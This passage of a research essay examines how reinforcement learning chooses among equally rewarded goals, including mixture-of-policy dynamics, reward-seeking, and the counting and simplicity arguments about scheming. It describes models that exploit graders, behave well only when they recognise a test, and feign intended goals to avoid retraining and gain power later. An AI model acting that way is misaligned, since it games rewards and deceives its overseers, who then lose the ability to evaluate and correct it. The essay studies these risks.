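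This could happen because a habit that works in only one environment gets less practice as the number of environments grows. If 10,000 training steps are split evenly among 10 environments, such a habit gets 1,000 steps of practice, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 steps in both cases, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. In Kawata and colleagues' theorem about induction heads, variety weakens positional shortcuts in a similar way.

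The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis. Even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety can make it dominant by the end of training. The variety needed grows by roughly the same factor for each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking.

But trying to do what the user asks also works across environments, as reward-seeking does, and so do general skills. One reader of *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which probably generalizes well without being reward-seeking. Variety in the environments therefore gives reason to expect general strategies to replace local habits, but it does not by itself favor reward-seeking over the intended aim. Imperfect grading could favor reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader then earns slightly more reward. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the range of environments in the o3 experiment,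 so it does not test the hypothesis.

### How the starting point decides

If two general strategies earn the same reward, the result may depend on how common each one was when reinforcement learning began. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study a model that behaves like a mixture of several fixed policies:

π(y|x) = Σ wᵢπᵢ(y|x),

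where x is the prompt, y is the response, and wᵢ is the probability of acting on policy i. In their analysis, training changes the weights but not the policies. Each weight is proportional to e^ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is an adjustable number, and training changes that number at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the average reward of policy i and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. The factor wᵢ is there because the model has to try a policy before training can reinforce it.

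Barzdukas and colleagues proved two results. Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear, and if several policies earn the maximum, whichever of them is more common at the start gains on the others. For two such policies, the second result follows from

d/dt ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄),

where r* is the maximum reward. The right side is positive whenever policy i is more common and some weight remains on policies that earn less.

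Suppose a model initially follows a reward-seeking policy 10% of the time and the intended policy 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both policies always receive a reward of 1, and failure receives 0. By the time the failure rate has fallen to 5%, these equations imply that the model follows the reward-seeking policy about 86% of the time and the intended policy about 9%. Training has increased the ratio between them from 2:1 to about 10:1, even though both policies always received the same reward.

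To demonstrate selection in a real model, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on two invented characters. Alice answered questions labeled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labeled "Distribution: B", and Bob did the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model acted as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, without rewarding either name. The model then acted as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B, so it refused questions that it answered correctly with label A.

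The effect also appeared with three other models, and with characters that differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. In a more elaborate version, the label was a year. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on tasks marked 2026, and later training on the 2026 tasks did not help with those marked 2027. These experiments show that training can select a whole pattern of behavior, including parts that the training tasks never use. But the researchers built the patterns into the models, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would do this.

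Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that chance can also affect which rewarded action a model comes to favor. Real training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled responses. In the paper's simulations, two equally rewarded actions started with the same probability, but individual runs often ended up strongly favoring one of them, depending on which the model happened to sample early. Larger samples and smaller updates reduced this variation between runs.

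Geodesic, an AI safety research group, also considered a case with unequal rewards. Honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and earns 0.8 on average, while exploiting the grader always earns 1. When both are rare, the average reward r̄ is close to zero, so honest work initially grows faster as long as exploitation is less than 80% as common. Once honest work dominates, r̄ approaches 0.8, so honest work gains almost nothing from further training, while exploitation earns 0.2 more than average. A good starting point therefore delays exploitation in this model but does not prevent it if training continues long enough.

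In another simulation, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking succeeded equally often in training but led to different behavior in a new situation. Changing the initial balance between them changed which one grew, and therefore the behavior in the new situation, but left the training curves the same.

These results depend on how training updates the weights. If each step multiplied a policy's probability by a factor that depended only on its reward, the relative probability of two equally rewarded policies would not change. Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way, and proposes experiments that vary how common a trait is before training. The assumption that policies stay fixed is also too simple. *Select and Improve* (2026), which studies training on reasoning problems, found that reinforcement learning selects among strategies a model already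 has, but that training on harder problems also improves those strategies. An initially rare policy might therefore catch up if the model learns to carry it out better.

### Other motives that earn the same reward

A model's rewards can also fit aims other than the intended one and the grader's approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that are maximally fit, meaning that they lead to the behavior training reinforces most. For example, a high score makes training reinforce a model's behavior, which may make developers more likely to deploy the model. A model could aim for the score, the reinforcement or deployment. All three give it a reason to score well in training, but they can lead to different behavior if a score doesn't affect later training. Redwood Research expects the boundaries between such motives to be blurry, and considers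 it far from certain that any of them will arise.

The grader gap could not easily distinguish these motives, because a model with any of them would care what the grader rewards. A similar experiment might distinguish them by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about, for example, which behavior earns a high score and which leads to deployment. No one has reported such a test.

Redwood Research also mentions inoculation prompting, which could make the intended motive nearly as fit as the others. Developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader, so that exploitation counts as following instructions. It is hard to tell whether this changes the motive or only the explanation for it. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that the technique might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to environments that resemble training, and argues that researchers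 cannot yet predict which will happen.

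## How far results about syntax carry over to goals

Experiments on English questions are much easier to control than experiments on goals, so it is tempting to use the results about syntax to predict what goals a model will learn. The comparison depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Several rules, or several goals, earn the same score throughout training.
2. The score therefore cannot choose between them.
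3. The learner's inductive bias makes the choice.
4. Only cases on which the candidates disagree reveal what it chose.

Researchers have drawn only parts of this parallel. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarize their o3 experiments. They compare reward-seeking to the CoinRun agent and to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Qin and colleagues relate their syntax results to grokking, unstable training and language acquisition, but not to goals. They caution that the results may not hold for larger models or models that learn many tasks. Applying the syntax results to goals is therefore an inference from the structure the two problems share.

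### Whether goals fit the argument

In question formation, the two rules fit the training data equally well by design, whereas different goals often earn only approximately equal reward. The gridworld agents that overvalued shields earned slightly less reward than they could have, and a reward-seeking model earns slightly more than a well-intentioned one wherever its grader makes mistakes. Over a long training run, such small differences can determine which goal the model learns. If each update made the higher-reward behavior 0.1% more common relative to the alternative, 10,000 updates would multiply the ratio between them by about 22,000.

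Reinforcement learning also differs from next-word training when several rules fit the training data equally well. Next-word training supplies the correct word at every position, even if the network gave that word almost no probability. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model produces. If a model would act on some goal in one response out of 10,000, then 1,000 sampled responses have about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A goal that is more common at the start can also become even more common relative to an equally rewarded one, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' mixtures of policies.

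*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems will behave well in training in order to gain power later, uses "inductive bias" in essentially the same sense as research on syntax. But for goals, the bias includes tendencies the model learned in pretraining. Most of the networks in the syntax research had no such tendencies because they started from random weights.

### What probably carries over

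In-distribution scores are weak evidence of which rule a model has learned. This is the safest lesson to carry over from syntax to goals, because it follows from the definition of underspecification and not from anything about grammar. Qin and colleagues' networks all answered every familiar question correctly, whichever rule they had learned. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about alignment tests, on which a reward-seeking model may score as well as one with the intended aim.

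Disambiguating examples should also help with goals, when developers can produce them. They determined which rule Ahuja and colleagues' networks learned and largely corrected the CoinRun agent. For more capable models, timing may also matter. Carlsmith notes that training penalizes a power-seeking goal whenever that goal reduces reward, but this stops working once the model understands its training well enough to pretend to have the intended goal. He suggests training intensively on difficult cases before that point. The syntax experiments cannot test this idea, because their networks never come to understand that they are in training.

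Results vary between random seeds in studies of both syntax and goals, but the size of this variation in large models is uncertain. Li and colleagues expect it to shrink with scale but not disappear. The o3 measurements come from a single training run, so they can't be used to estimate variation between seeds.

Earlier training affected later learning in studies of both syntax and goals. Pretraining changed which rule networks learned from ambiguous questions, and maze agents kept preferences from their first goal. Reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does, so earlier training probably matters even more for a language model's goals than it did for syntax.

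### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers knew the two main candidate rules for English questions in advance, but networks also learned others, such as moving whichever auxiliary is not negated to the front. Goals have no agreed list of candidates. A test can show which of the proposed goals best fits an agent's behavior, but the agent may have learned one that nobody proposed, as with the maze agents that seemed to seek yellow objects but had learned something else.

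A network that forms questions also cannot tell a test from ordinary use, whereas a language model may be able to. Ngo and colleagues use the term situational awareness for a model's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances when it acts. They describe an earlier experiment in which small programs called digital organisms evolved to recognize evaluations, stop their unwanted behavior during them and resume it afterward. Such evasion therefore doesn't require language or much intelligence.

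Suppose a model pursues the intended goal whenever it recognizes a test and some other goal the rest of the time. It will give the intended answer on every test item it recognizes, even those written to separate the two goals. Occasional failures to recognize a test could reveal the other goal, but perhaps not reliably. A model that recognizes 99% of tests would recognize all 200 in a set of independent tests about 13% of the time.

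Models already show some awareness of grading. Højmark and colleagues cite reports on two of Anthropic's models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behavior. Højmark and colleagues note that neither result measures reward-seeking directly.

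The models also differ greatly in size. The transformers in the main syntax experiments have roughly 12 to 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 70 words. Carlsmith's calculations about goals use a model with a trillion parameters, at least 40,000 times as many. Experiments on small networks can show that models with perfect scores sometimes follow different rules, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in large networks.

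The experimenters counted the hierarchical rule as correct only because English uses it, so its success does not show that training favors what developers intend. One mixture of training sentences led every network to the linear rule, and in the bracket task more networks learned the counting rule than the nesting rule. Developers' intentions affect training only through the data, the rewards and the design of the network.

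### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers have tried to predict goals with more general arguments. The best known is about scheming, which Carlsmith defines as performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He considers four kinds of model that could all earn high reward. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training gives it a reason to plan:

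| Kind of model | What it ultimately wants |
|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode |
| Misgeneralized model | Something that closely tracks gold coins in this episode |
| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode |
| Schemer | Almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness |

A schemer collects the coins because doing well in training helps it later, for example by keeping training from changing its goal. Since almost any long-term goal could motivate this, there are far more possible schemers than other kinds of models. According to the strict counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

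The count depends on scheming being a good strategy. If it isn't, most long-term goals don't lead to good performance in training. Carlsmith has doubts about whether it is, because training might keep changing the model's goal however well the model performs, and the model's chance of gaining power later might be too small to justify the effort.

Critics have mostly attacked the inference that training is more likely to find a certain kind of solution because there are more solutions of that kind. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the examples, and almost none of them add correctly on other problems. By this reasoning, the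 network should fail on new problems, but it generalizes. Training can also reach bad solutions. In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images.

Question formation is another counterexample. A test of 10,000 withheld questions, each with two auxiliaries to choose from, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, all consistent with the training questions. Nearly all of these sets score between 48% and 52%. Yet Qin and colleagues' stable networks scored 0% or 100%, whether trained on the original data or on any mixture of copying pairs they tried, so counting the possible sets of answers would have predicted neither outcome.

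Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favor one. The result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. The question has no single answer until you specify how to draw the chord. Similarly, a count of goals means little without knowing something about how training arrives at one.

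In a discussion of that essay, a critic argued that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of goals. The essay's author agreed that counting gives some evidence, but pointed out that evolution often produces legs, even though most DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs. When a selection process favors an outcome, its rarity is only weak evidence that it is improbable.

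Carlsmith also rejects the strict argument. He points out that someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training could also offset a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals to every non-scheming one if each of 100 steps halved the scheming share. But those steps have to favor non-schemers, either because schemers earn less reward or because training penalizes them in some other way. Without such a difference, more steps may not help, just as another 100 ambiguous questions would not rule out the linear rule.

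Carlsmith does accept what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans would be a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that, by the same hazy argument, one would also have expected overfitting. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

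The overfitting comparison undermines the count but does not justify such a low estimate. It shows only that networks generalize to new inputs of a familiar kind, and networks that learn the linear rule do that too.

A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay used CoinRun as evidence against predicting what a model will learn by counting the rules that fit its training data. An astronomical number of strange policies would have fit the levels with a moved coin, but the agent learned to go for the coin. Steven Byrnes replied that CoinRun agents are not capable of scheming. He argued that if a model can scheme, nearly every goal fits every training task, because the best way to achieve the goal is to give the right answers until training ends. If he is right, success with disambiguating examples in simple games is weak evidence about models that can scheme.

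Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a definite goal to count. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies that are also small black dots. Evolution could not favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots, since both would catch the same food. Belrose and Pope respond that there is no fact about exactly what the frog aims at, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to face.

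This answers a puzzle about the meaning of goals but doesn't solve the practical problem. A frog will either snap at a drifting black seed or ignore it, whatever we say about its aims. The linear rule is also only a pattern of behavior, and it produces wrong questions whether or not the network has a goal. The objection does weaken one assumption behind the count, that a model stores its goal separately, so any goal could be swapped in without changing the rest of the model.

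### Whether simplicity can predict a goal

Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting rests on a basic mathematical mistake. Replies to their essay explain that it matters whether we count functions or networks, because many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and simpler functions have more such settings.

A toy calculation shows the effect. Treat a network as a program of N random bits. If a rule takes k bits to write, the remaining N − k bits can be anything, so the share of programs that follow the rule is

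2ᴺ⁻ᵏ / 2ᴺ = 2⁻ᵏ.

Memorizing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,200 bits, so about 2⁻¹⁴²⁰⁰ of all programs do this, however they handle other problems. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, programs that add are about 2¹³²⁰⁰ times as common as programs that memorize. If we count programs, we should therefore expect networks to generalize, so the comparison with overfitting no longer refutes counting arguments in general.

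We can apply the same method to goals. Suppose the intended goal takes h bits to specify, while scheming takes c bits of extra machinery and then works with any goal. Programs with the intended goal have a share of 2⁻ʰ and schemers have a share of 2⁻ᶜ, so schemers are more common if c is smaller than h. Byrnes makes a similar argument by comparing the phrases "the goal is" and "the goal is helpfulness". The shorter phrase leaves the goal to whatever random bits come next. He also argues that c should be small for a powerful AI, because it could already plan and deceive. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, but thinks this may be very weak evidence against scheming.

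Carlsmith thinks that h is small too. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so making one of them its goal only requires a pointer to that concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient pointer takes about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning required for scheming outweighs this saving.

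Saving 50 bits matters little if simplicity only frees parameters for other uses, but in the toy calculation, where training selects each solution with probability 2⁻ᵏ for a description of k bits, it changes the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way, and the syntax results give a reason for caution. Under such a rule, if two solutions fit the data equally well and one wins in only one run out of 50, its description can be only about six bits longer than the other's. The linear and hierarchical rules both appeared among networks with the same training data, and it would be quite a coincidence if two such different rules had almost the same length.

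"Simple" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on which rule the network learns. Belrose and Pope object that if it means "likely", the argument is circular. Li and colleagues conclude from the varying effects of weight decay that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings. A measure of simplicity that works for one network may therefore fail for another.

Belrose and Pope give a more specific reason to doubt scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. This tendency has limits, since a network can switch rules on unfamiliar inputs. Some bracket classifiers, for example, used the first-symbol heuristic only on unfamiliar strings, though that is not scheming.

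If training strongly favored the simplest long-term goal, that goal might have nothing to do with the training task. In Carlsmith's example, a model learns to collect gold coins but ends up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because that is the simplest goal. He is skeptical of this prediction, and the game experiments support him. Agents learned to move right, collect keys or follow another player, all of which had helped them earn rewards in training.

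Simplicity also has an advantage in syntax that it may lack for goals. The hierarchical rule uses structure that also helps a network predict other sentences in its data. Carlsmith points out that, unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a simple theory to match. Pretraining text describes what people want, so a model has to learn those concepts to predict it. But a schemer would need the same concepts to behave well in training, so learning what people want does not make a model adopt it as a goal.
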